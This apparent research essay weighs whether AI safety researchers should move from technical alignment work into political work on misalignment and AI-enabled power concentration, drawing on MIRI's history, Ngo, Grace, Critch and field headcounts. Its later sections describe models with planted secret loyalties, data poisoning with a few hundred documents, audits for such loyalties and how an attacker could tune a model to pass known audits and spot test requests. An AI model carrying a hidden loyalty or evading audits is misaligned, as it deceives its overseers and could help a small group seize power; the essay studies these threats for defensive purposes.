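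He thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he planned for the first-mover case. He expected the work to be useful even if he was wrong, much as a bridge built for trucks will also hold cars, and thought the field could then switch to a majoritarian strategy of making most AIs friendly. But by his own account that strategy takes decades, so people who wait until they know they need a political movement will probably start one too late.

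The local plan also involves politics. An AI that could stop every rival would be more powerful than any government, and somebody would have to decide what it valued. Yudkowsky wanted it to have humane values and not just obey its makers, which is an important difference from a coup, but people outside the group would have to trust the group's claim that this was its aim.

Still, Yudkowsky's classification explains better than skill does why someone might choose misalignment over power concentration. Stopping a group from seizing power is mostly majoritarian work, because a great many people have to refuse to go along with it, including judges, legislators, soldiers and rival companies. A small team can check whether an AI model has hidden loyalties, but somebody with authority has to let the team in and act on what it finds. Yudkowsky also classed slowing down a dangerous technology as a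 difficult majoritarian strategy. He thought that halting one, which MIRI now campaigns for, usually required unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible.

### How political work can do harm

In the example of ten identical technical people, even poor political work was better than none. But if a clumsy campaign makes matters worse, none of the ten should move into politics, even if nobody better has come forward.

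In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, gave a general reason to expect trouble. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its worries, tries to keep some research secret and recruits students. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more than most because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that the matter is urgent and recruit from an elite with similar motives.

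Outsiders can't easily tell sincere motives from self-interested ones, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo thought this habit was sensible and explained much of the hostility toward the AI safety community. Critics had attacked its reliance on billionaires, journalists had described it as a kind of conspiracy, and an opposing movement had formed around open-source AI. He expected political struggles over AI to get harder as the technology became more important, because people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in. If he is right, a mathematician's comparative disadvantage in politics will grow.

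Ngo, however, recommended political and institutional work rather than a retreat into technical work. He suggested informing the public and designing mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated, because outsiders are less likely to see either as a grab for power. Some of the activities that he thought looked suspicious, such as efforts to control how AI systems get their values, are part of technical alignment research. He also warned against believing that it is one's own job to ensure that things go well, since this tempts people to control everybody else. This warning counts against the local strategy, in which a small group tries to settle the outcome for the whole world.

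Work on power concentration could backfire in specific ways. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, yet advises most people for now to bear the risk in mind without working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. Writing about how a small group could take over might give such a group ideas. Warnings might also lead people to seize power because they expect others to. And a measure against one danger can worsen another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to take over, but could make it easier for officials to do so.

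80,000 Hours tells people to work on something other than power concentration if they lack good judgement about what might backfire and have nobody to advise them. This is an argument from skill, though it doesn't apply only to mathematicians. The charity also thinks some kinds of work on the problem are safer than others. For example, an ambitious politician could learn more from a detailed description of how to stage a coup than from a method for auditing AI models. Auditing is technical work, so programmers can work on power concentration with less risk of backfiring. 80,000 Hours thinks working on the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option for anyone well placed to do it.

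Even skilled people with good intentions can do harm when they act on their own judgement. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group whose members all want the common good and can each take an initiative that affects the others. If each relies only on personal judgement, someone will go ahead more often than is best, which they called the unilateralist's curse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a public campaign would do harm, and that each of 20 organizations has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If they were all much better judges, each with a 2 percent chance of error, it would still be about 33 percent. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. Consulting others would therefore help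 professional lobbyists as well as amateurs. It would also help technical researchers decide whether to publish something dangerous.

### How strong is the evidence of backfiring?

Ngo's examples show that people criticized the AI safety community, but not that its political efforts left the world worse off than silence would have. Ngo also wrote that it is easy to overrate bad publicity and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity does. The argument depends on how often amateur political work does harm, compared with how often it helps or does nothing, and neither Ngo nor 80,000 Hours offers an estimate.

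Ngo has also claimed more broadly that activist groups are especially prone to bringing about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to him, disputes the concept and some of his examples. One of these is liberalism, which is an odd example because it spread over half the world. It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that activists usually have opponents, who can exploit mistakes that would do little harm in a laboratory.

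A reader who later reviewed Ngo's 2024 post thought it had missed the main problem. The reader argued that in the United States, almost any issue that becomes prominent also becomes partisan, and AI safety people can't prevent this without deep changes to the electoral system. On this view, anyone who wants a law passed must accept some polarization in exchange for public attention. If this is right, even skilled campaigners would polarize the issue, so the argument against politics no longer depends on the campaigners being amateurs.

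Staying out of politics also has risks. As a commenter on *Richard Ngo's shortform* pointed out, stories about advocacy going wrong are easy to reverse. A gloomy story about technical research and a hopeful one about advocacy would make an equally strong argument. Choosing between the two requires comparing their likely results, and a vivid account of one campaign's failure doesn't provide that comparison.

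Ngo's emphasis has since changed. In more recent comments, he argues that AI companies captured much of the AI safety movement because its members were too reluctant to confront them. He has noticed that whenever someone criticizes the companies, others quickly give reasons why this particular action will cause a terrible backlash. He also writes that fear of OpenAI's executives governed many of his actions while he worked there. These comments are compatible with what he wrote in 2024, since a movement can be both too eager for influence and too timid towards the companies that employ its members. But they suggest that people may believe such actions will backfire partly because the belief spares them an unpleasant argument.

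### If the researchers had been lawyers

Suppose MIRI's staff in 2013 had been lawyers with the same beliefs about AI. Any reason for technical work that would still have persuaded them can't have depended on mathematical skill.

| Reason | What it mainly depends on | Would it have persuaded lawyers? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's record and MIRI's workshops | Skill and experience | No |
| Good strategic research is hard to buy | The supply of able people | Less, since lawyers could do some of it |
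| Mathematics wins academic attention | The subject | Yes |
| Oxford and Cambridge have more prestige | The institution | Yes, unless the lawyers had prestige too |
| A small group could solve the problem | How AI develops | Yes |
| Clumsy politics does harm | Political skill | Much less |
| Outsiders distrust people who seek power | The community's position | Yes, but only against some kinds of politics |
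| Publicity gives power-seekers ideas | The subject | Yes, for work on power concentration |

Most of the reasons for leaving politics to others are about the subject, the institution or the world, and the most important is the small-group strategy. Lawyers who believed that the first powerful AI would settle humanity's future, and that politics takes decades, should have looked for mathematicians to fund. If they had instead expected many AI systems of similar strength, they would have had much less reason to do so and could have started on legislation at once.

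The lawyers would still have had to choose their own jobs. They couldn't have proved theorems and had less reason to fear being clumsy in politics, so they might well have done the political work and paid for the mathematics. Mathematicians could have proved the theorems and paid lawyers to do the politics. MIRI didn't plan for this in 2013. It couldn't afford to hire all the mathematicians it might have wanted, and the people it expected to take over its outreach worked for other institutes with their own priorities.

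## The case for more political and institutional work

In 2013, MIRI could give reasons for preferring mathematics to outreach. But Katja Grace, who had worked there, later thought that people in AI safety had dismissed trying to slow AI down, a large area of politics, without much thought.

### Two standards of ambition

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, caricatures a conversation that she felt had gone on around her for years. In it, some people want to prevent catastrophe by designing a godlike AI that is perfectly good. They know this sounds ambitious, but they think it matters enormously and that they may be clever enough to do it. After fifteen years they give up. Someone then suggests trying not to build the dangerous AI at all, and they reply that this is clearly hopeless because it would mean coordinating a great many people.

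Grace wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI down was a good idea, though her first guess was "probably". She was surer that people shouldn't judge political plans and alignment plans by such different standards. If Yudkowsky had treated the obstacles to alignment in 2005 as her friends treated political obstacles, she wrote, he would have given up and there would be no AI safety community. She based this on her own corner of the community, and thought things might be different in Washington.

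She lists ten reasons she had heard for not trying, and some less flattering motives, such as discomfort with opposing other people's projects. Three of these come close to being about skill, but none is that mathematicians would make bad lobbyists.

One objection is that persuasion is hopeless, because it is hard enough to convince AI professors, let alone the public. Grace replied that the median machine learning researcher in a survey already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. She had also never had trouble discussing the subject with strangers, including many Uber drivers and a make-up artist who spoke at length about the dangers of AI. These conversations are weak evidence, since a driver has little reason to disagree with a passenger. But Grace wasn't sure that anyone needed to convince the public. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of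 AI companies would slow AI development a fair amount, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

Another objection is that regulators don't understand advanced AI and would therefore regulate it badly. Grace thought this mattered much less if the aim was only to slow AI development, because it takes far less understanding to stop a car from working than to make it run well. That seems right for a general slowdown, but not for preventing power concentration. A law about who may command a country's military AI systems has to be right in its details, because a badly written one could give control of the systems to the person it was supposed to restrain.

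People also tended to count only what the AI safety community could do itself. They worried that if "we" asked for regulation, "our" friendships with researchers at AI companies would suffer. Grace pointed out that plenty of people outside the community also have a stake and could ask for it instead. She argued that if anyone has a good option, then so does someone who can talk to them. This complicates the skills argument, which says that other people can do the political work. A mathematician who believes that could at least spend a few afternoons telling some of those people that the work needs doing, without changing careers.

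### Is it really a race?

Many people thought that slowing down was pointless because someone less careful would build the dangerous system first. Grace tested this argument with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows a player's average result for building and for holding off.

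| Chance that building destroys everything | If the other player holds off | If the other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | Build 9, hold off 0 | Build −1, hold off −10 |
| 50 percent | Build −1, hold off 0 | Build −6, hold off −10 |
| 100 percent | Build −11, hold off 0 | Build −11, hold off −10 |

If there is no risk of destruction, this is an ordinary arms race, and each player should build regardless of what the other does. If destruction is certain, neither player should build. If the risk is 50 percent, each player should do what the other does, so both can safely hold off if each expects the other to.

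With these payoffs, the arms race ends once the chance of destruction passes 45 percent. That threshold depends heavily on how bad destruction is. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the arms race would end at about 8 percent. Grace made up the numbers and didn't think they described the real situation. But they show that a political campaign might only need to give each side good information about the danger and the other side's intentions, which is a lot easier than getting rivals to keep a treaty that each would gain by breaking.

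She also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one case, a careful player faces a rival who does no safety work, and building carries a 7 percent chance of doom. The careful player does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race, because the winner will use half of that work. If the real world resembles this model, technical research could be worth doing even for people who have no hope of building the first powerful AI, and Yudkowsky's plan for a small group to build it first would look much less attractive.

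### Reasons for a double standard

Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation of AI research to fail because nearly everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought trying would do great harm by making AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Grace answered that governments hold back valuable technologies all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Grace also argued that AI researchers need not become enemies, since many of them think AI could be catastrophic too and presumably don't want to cause that.

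A vaccine is much easier to hold back than a technology that rival armies want. Political plans also need more people to cooperate than technical plans do, and they can do more harm if they fail.

But these are reasons to compare the two kinds of plan carefully, and Grace's complaint was that people stopped before comparing them. Even a small delay might be very valuable, since each extra year gives researchers more time, and governments and public opinion can change a lot in a year. Still, someone who accepted her point about standards might judge alignment as harshly as people judged politics, and give up on both.

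### What people do with a technical result

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had followed debates about existential risk for about fifteen years, argued in 2024 that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. He thought many researchers were looking for such a field so that they wouldn't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He rejected a modest defence of staying in research, which is that even if political work on misalignment is promising, an advance in alignment helps whoever ends up using it.

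Alignment research nearly always speeds up AI development too. A system that does exactly what its user intends could help a user write the code for a more dangerous system, and a truthful system will also give truthful answers to somebody building something unsafe. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps developers understand their systems, which also helps them build the next ones faster. Critch observed that companies adopt alignment work almost at once, because a model that does what people want is a better product.

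The risk of power concentration strengthens his case. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a person who wants to make a model secretly loyal to them has to solve a version of the alignment problem and be confident the solution worked. Otherwise, they may hand power to a system with other goals. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that people might hesitate to attempt a takeover with AI that could turn on them. Good alignment methods would remove this reason to hesitate. The hesitation may not offer much protection anyway, since the post's author thinks many such people would accept a 90 percent chance of losing control to the AI in exchange for a 10 percent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

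Critch said he was not for or against any area of research, so he was not telling researchers to leave alignment for politics. He wanted technical staff to think explicitly about who would use their ideas, and how. He also thought that faster progress could sometimes be safer, because if AI arrives later, there may be far more computing power available for it to suddenly use.

Political work depends on other people in the same way. A law on AI can be useless if nobody enforces it, or harmful if the wrong people do. A technical result can also be worth having even if it isn't good in every situation. If nobody can control a very capable system, it hardly matters whether the people in charge of it are decent. So Critch's argument doesn't show that technical people should change jobs, but it does rule out the version of the skills argument in which researchers produce good results and leave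 the consequences to other people. A researcher might respond by working on something else technical, not publishing, or spending a month finding out what a company would do with the result.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Technical people can also work on power concentration directly. *AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends several defences that require technical skill, including audits of AI models and security that stops employees from tampering with training. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists similar measures.

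The audits look for secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having one if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organization's interests without telling the people who use and check it. Such a model could do its ordinary work well for years. If it then helped train its successors or ran military equipment, it might put the person it served in a position to take over.

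*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways a company could check whether its new model secretly serves the chief executive. Auditors could start with the training data, logs and code history, because whoever planted the loyalty had to change something and may have left traces there. In an earlier experiment, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after they found the training data that had put it there.

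The auditors could then test the model's behaviour. They list the people who might have wanted the model's loyalty and had some means of getting it, then ask the model to help with the same harmful task on behalf of each person, changing only the name. If the model refuses to help anyone except the chief executive, something is wrong. The requests have to be realistic, because a competent attacker will have trained the model to refuse requests that are obviously tests.

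Researchers can also use interpretability methods. They can train a small detector, called a probe, to detect the model's internal activity associated with deference or authority, then check whether the probe responds more strongly to text about the chief executive than to text about comparable people. Auditors could also pretend to be the chief executive. A loyal model needs some way to identify the person it serves, perhaps a password or a writing style, and if auditors can reproduce that signal, they can observe how the model behaves.

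Auditors can look for a loyalty that someone has secretly planted in a model with the same kinds of methods that alignment researchers use to look for goals a model has picked up by accident. In some ways a planted loyalty should be easier to find, because an accidental goal could be almost anything, while the list of plausible beneficiaries is fairly short. The threat of punishment may also deter people from planting loyalties, but it can't stop a training process from producing accidental goals. However, a person can learn which tests the auditors use and keep adjusting the model until it passes them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that current audits often miss loyalties that researchers have planted.

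Security keeps people from planting the loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends strict limits on who can reach the systems used for training, logs that nobody can alter, programmes to catch malicious insiders, and records of where training data came from. Securing the data is hard because an attacker doesn't need to change much of it. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. When a model may already have a hidden loyalty, companies can monitor its actions and block the harmful ones. The danger is political, but this work is technical, and most of it suits security engineers and machine learning researchers better than logicians.

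### How far can technical defences go?

So technical skill isn't a reason to work on misalignment rather than power concentration today. Early researchers had less of a choice, because no models like the current ones existed to audit in 2013.

A defender of the early field could also say that the choice between the two problems mattered less than it seemed. In a passage quoted in *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, Davidson describes nearly the same sequence of events for both. People develop superhuman AI that is either misaligned or controlled by a small group, and the AI then seizes power for itself or for the group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think audits, monitoring, transparency and security would help against both. If they are right, people who spent years learning to find accidental goals in AI were also unintentionally preparing to find deliberately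 planted ones.

Auditing seems to help only with the part of the problem that somebody is hiding. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a company openly writes into its rules, while secret ones need technical solutions because their makers design them to escape scrutiny. If a government openly trains its military systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, an audit will only confirm what is already public. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, whose author has a mostly technical background, suggests that policy will probably be the biggest lever. It describes economic power as the hardest part for technical people to do anything about. An audit won't help workers whose labour has lost its value because AI can do their jobs,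 for example.

Technical defences can also threaten the people who would have to approve them. 80,000 Hours worries that powerful people could remove a safeguard that gets in their way, and a chief executive who wants a loyal model is unlikely to hire good auditors. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect market incentives to generate enough funding for research and engineering. Somebody has to persuade the US government to take the steps they recommend, which are to organize simulated attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards, fund research and set up a centre where companies and security agencies can share information about threats.

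Work on the two problems can also conflict. A reply to *AI-enabled Coups* on the Alignment Forum says that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check whether each measure against coups makes an AI takeover more likely. Its author thought audits would help with both problems but some other measures might not. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a sole remaining developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, so breaking up its monopoly could bring that pressure back.

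When Hadshar announced her profile on power concentration in *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) replied that they thought the risk was at least as great as that of an AI takeover. The grantmaker wrote that effective altruists and AI safety researchers had historically concentrated on misalignment, "but I’m not sure if that choice has held up." The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and offered to consider funding people who wanted to move into it.

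This is one person's tentative opinion, though that person helps decide where money goes. It doesn't imply that the choice was wrong when people made it. The grantmaker expected the first 50 people in the area to have a rough time, because they would have to work out what the problems were before they could solve them. Early alignment researchers had to do much the same. Some of them had shown that they could make progress on a question nobody had yet stated properly, a skill that may be scarcer than either mathematics or lobbying.

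Another commenter wanted to ban superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe, which would address both problems. Hadshar replied that power could become dangerously concentrated before AI reaches that level, so a ban might have to cover less capable systems and come quite soon.

### Why MIRI put policy first

A ban of roughly this kind had been MIRI's own goal since 2023. Bourgon explained the new strategy in January 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, giving two main reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of research.

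MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In 2017 it began a new research programme that relied more on engineering, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

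In 2023 the public was more receptive to warnings about AI risk than MIRI had expected at the beginning of the year. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* that March called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

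Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later.

### Does the reversal refute the skills argument?

MIRI's priorities changed a great deal between 2020 and 2023, though its staff's skills can't have changed much. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if everyone judged those skills correctly. Suppose a researcher can produce either 10 units of research or 1 unit of policy work in a year, and a unit of either is worth 1. A year of research is then worth ten times as much as a year of policy work. Now suppose the value of a unit of research falls to 0.2, because it will probably come too late, and the value of a unit of policy work rises to 3, because politicians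 have started to listen. A year of research is now worth 2 and a year of policy work is worth 3, so the researcher should switch to policy work despite still being ten times as productive at research.

Bourgon's reasons mostly fit this pattern. They concern how tractable the two kinds of work are, and he presents the reversal as a response to recent events. A commenter who defended the new strategy, and who wrote about MIRI as "we", said they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they didn't think alignment would take too long. The reversal is therefore consistent with the modest claim that skill is one factor to weigh, but hard to reconcile with the idea that being good at mathematics is enough to decide what to work on.

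But some of the new evidence was about skill, because the response to Yudkowsky's article suggested that MIRI was better at reaching the public than it had thought. It is hard to tell how much of this MIRI could have learned earlier. Bourgon attributes much of the change in public discussion to the release of ChatGPT, and an article in 2013 might have been ignored. But MIRI also had few chances to find out how good it was at outreach during the ten years it left that work to others.

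MIRI's pessimism about research is also open to dispute. One commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. The commenter compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption. On this view, MIRI should have looked for researchers who thought differently before it turned to policy.

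An organization can also change its priorities without giving each of its researchers a new job. MIRI planned to keep doing alignment research while it expanded its communications team. It relied on other organizations for some advocacy because US tax law limits what a charity like MIRI can do.

Thiergart, the research manager, thought research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage and wanted to expand it by hiring more people for experimental work. But she didn't want to return to MIRI's 2013 plan. She thought the research should increasingly support regulation, for instance by working out how to measure whether an AI system is safe enough to meet a legal standard. MIRI's older theoretical work might help with this. She also thought that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, more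 than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing the companies and building agreement among scientists than by hoping for substantial regulation.

Her disagreement with Bourgon was therefore partly about which political work to do. A regulator can't make companies pass a safety test that nobody has designed, and MIRI's researchers were much better qualified to design one than most lobbyists were.

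## Whether anyone else did the political work

Thiergart's plan for MIRI depended on other people, because a safety test is useful to a regulator only if somebody has persuaded a legislature to create the regulator and somebody then makes companies take the test. The skills argument for keeping technical people in technical work also assumes that others will handle the politics. Headcounts give a rough idea of whether those people existed.

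### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Each time he listed the organizations he could find, estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each had, and added them up.

| Year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
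|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 300 | about 100 | 75 percent |
| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | 55 percent |

If these totals are right, the technical side doubled in three years while the non-technical side grew fivefold. That would strengthen the skills argument, which depended on other people joining to do the non-technical work.

McAleese's counts for individual organizations are rough. For 2025, he looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He probably counted too few people at the large AI companies. He lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had included only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating. Adding 100 technical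 safety staff at these companies would raise the technical share for 2025 only from 55 to 58 percent.

The two years are harder to compare because the lists cover different kinds of people. The 2022 count covered researchers trying to reduce existential risk, while the 2025 count also includes campaigners, civil servants, and institutes that mostly study harms AI is already causing. A commenter also disputed the 2022 figure, going through the non-technical list one organization at a time, finding several with few or no full-time safety researchers, and arriving at about 55 people instead of 100. McAleese accepted some of these corrections. With 55 non-technical researchers, the technical share in 2022 would have been 85 percent.

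A fairer comparison would use one list for both years. The organizations on McAleese's 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 account for 386 technical FTEs and 294 non-technical ones, a technical share of 57 percent. Using that as the 2022 share assumes that none of them has grown since, which can't be right. But for them to have had 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, the non-technical organizations would have had to nearly triple in size while the technical ones grew by less than a third. So a good part of the apparent shift toward politics may come from a change in which organizations were listed.

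Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. In July of that year, people arguing for more advocacy were still quoting the 2025 figures.

### Who the non-technical people are

McAleese's table of non-technical organizations adds up to 489 FTEs at 45 organizations, and they do very different things.

| Kind of organization | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies in the EU, UK and US | 85 | 17 percent |
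| Organizations that McAleese classes as advocacy | 79 | 16 percent |
| AI Now Institute and Ada Lovelace Institute | 30 | 6 percent |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 | 4 percent |
| Everyone else, mostly research and governance institutes | 275 | 56 percent |

More than half of the government staff are at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. McAleese's figure of 50 for the office is a guess, and it makes up a tenth of the non-technical total. The UK's AI Security Institute has 25 (and another 50 on the technical list), and its American counterpart has 10. Including two Chinese organizations that arguably count as official would bring the government total to 100.

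These officials are good evidence that people outside the early field could do institutional work on AI once governments wanted it. But none of the three bodies existed before 2023, and civil servants mostly carry out policies that others have fought for. They can't very well campaign for a law that their government doesn't support.

AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 people each, developed outside the AI safety community and mostly study how companies and governments use AI today. Including two university institutes with similarly broad interests, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, would raise the outside total from 30 people to 60. The higher figure is generous, because a Leverhulme Centre employee guessed that only about a quarter of the 25 people McAleese counted there do work relevant to very advanced AI.

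The advocacy figure of 79 people comes from nine organizations. Pause AI and The Future Society have nearly half of the people, and MIRI is listed with five.

"Non-technical" is also a wider category than "political". It includes 20 people at Epoch AI, which forecasts trends in AI, and 15 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Their work may well help people in politics, but they don't ask legislators for anything themselves.

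### Research and advocacy

A separate 2025 estimate of the AI governance workforce in the United States sorts people by job title. It counts 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It excludes civil servants and anyone working on technical alignment.

The person who made this estimate had a stake in it, because he ran an advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund, and he used the ratio to argue that researchers should move into advocacy. He also didn't publish the list of names, so the estimate is hard to check. But an even smaller share of the people in McAleese's worldwide table work for advocacy groups, and McAleese wasn't trying to make this point.

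Some researchers also talk to policymakers. If all 200 spent a tenth of their time doing so and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, there would still be nearly three researchers for every advocate.

Whether that is too many depends on what the research is for. The estimate's author compared policy research to surveying a building site. A surveyor is worth having on a site with a thousand builders, but if only two people are building a house, it would be foolish for one of them to survey full time. The comparison is persuasive if advocates already know what to ask for and there are too few of them to ask. It is less persuasive if nobody has worked out what a good law would look like. The estimate also leaves out civil servants and legislators' staff, who use policy research too, so it may undercount the people who put the research to use.

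AI companies, meanwhile, were well represented. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Other people were doing political work on AI, but much of it was for companies that the AI safety community wanted to restrain. The example with ten technical people assumed that outsiders could only help. If opponents cancelled out two units of political work and nobody else was doing any, the best number of technical people to move would rise from five to six.

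### People who already work on concentrated power

Far fewer people have worked on AI-enabled power concentration than on AI safety as a whole. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organizations, and even fewer working on it full time. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, published in 2026, estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time. It says most of the work is done by Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, which is its author's own organization. McAleese's lists have eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research, so the estimate of a dozen is at least roughly right.

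On the other hand, many people work against concentrated power in general. 80,000 Hours mentions governments, the legal system, academia and civil society. A judge who strikes down an unlawful decree makes it harder for a small group to take over, even if the judge has never thought about AI.

Many of these people have also thought about AI. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 funders, researchers, advocates and policy experts from places like the Brennan Center for Justice, the Mozilla Foundation and the research institute Data & Society. Among other things, they worried that six to eight firms dominate access to chips, computing power and data, that AI companies have too much influence through lobbying, and that governments are expanding AI surveillance. Only two of the 40 worked for organizations on McAleese's non-technical list, so his count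 misses nearly all of this neighbouring field. The number of people doing political work on AI must be well above 500.

The neighbouring field also has money. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobbies and goes to regulators on civil liberties. By comparison, in September 2025 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a programme of that size, started partly to find out who was working on the problem. It funded 13 projects, which the institute calls early efforts.

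The skills argument, then, was arguably right about power concentration. According to that argument, other people would do the political work, and lawyers, journalists and campaigners were doing it. Most of them were surely better at politics than the average logician, and they didn't need an AI researcher to tell them that control over AI matters. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges people to make AI a fight about power instead of progress.

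But most of them seem to be working on a different problem. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases where most of the world's people lose power severely and for a long time. The neighbouring field is mainly concerned with the power that companies and governments have now. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, the eight research teams it backed found that concentration in AI markets is "not a future risk" and already gets worse with every investment round. The teams were studying how Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate cloud computing, which matters but is far less extreme than a general commanding an obedient robot army.

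Some groups oppose looking further ahead. In its submission to a United Nations consultation, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked governments to move beyond a narrow focus on AI safety and to start from people's actual experience rather than "hypothetical future risks". It had in mind harms such as the exploitation of data workers and gender-based violence. These harms are real and a coalition of digital rights groups has good reason to put them first, but it isn't going to work on coups that nobody has attempted.

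Both readings are partly right, because only some defences work against both problems. Limits on government surveillance, protection for whistleblowers and independent courts help against today's abuses and would also hinder a future takeover. The neighbouring field was already working on several of these, but not on how to tell whether a model is secretly loyal to a chief executive, or on who should be able to give orders to an automated army.

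Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) divides the problem in much the same way. It lists twelve areas, including surveillance, autonomous weapons and the oversight of AI in government, and notes that most of them already have active research communities. But it also says that too few people work directly on the AI-driven problem. On autonomous weapons, for example, researchers already study whether humans have meaningful control over today's weapons and whether the weapons comply with international law. Longview would rather fund work on chains of command for much more autonomous forces, where a single person might end up controlling all of them.

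This suggests that political skill wasn't what was missing. In its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, Forethought looks for experts in fields like national security, antitrust and democratic backsliding, but it also wants people who are willing to consider scenarios with very advanced AI. There are many thousands of antitrust lawyers, but few have spent much time imagining a company whose workforce is almost entirely AI.

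The early AI safety researchers had spent years imagining things like that. This experience was perhaps their clearest advantage over the lawyers, and it is as useful for drafting a law as for proving a theorem. So even if they were right to leave lobbying to others, they had something to contribute to political work on power concentration that the people already doing it mostly lacked.

### The partner in 2013, 2022 and 2026

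When MIRI chose mathematics in 2013, hardly anyone else was doing the political work. Only three organizations on McAleese's non-technical list existed by then: CSER, the Center on Long-Term Risk and DeepMind. Even with their 2025 staff numbers, the first two would have had eight people between them, and DeepMind was a three-year-old start-up that surely didn't have ten people working on governance. The colleagues MIRI was relying on at Oxford and Cambridge were talking mainly to academics. Civil liberties groups and competition authorities had existed for decades, but there was little advanced AI for them to worry about.

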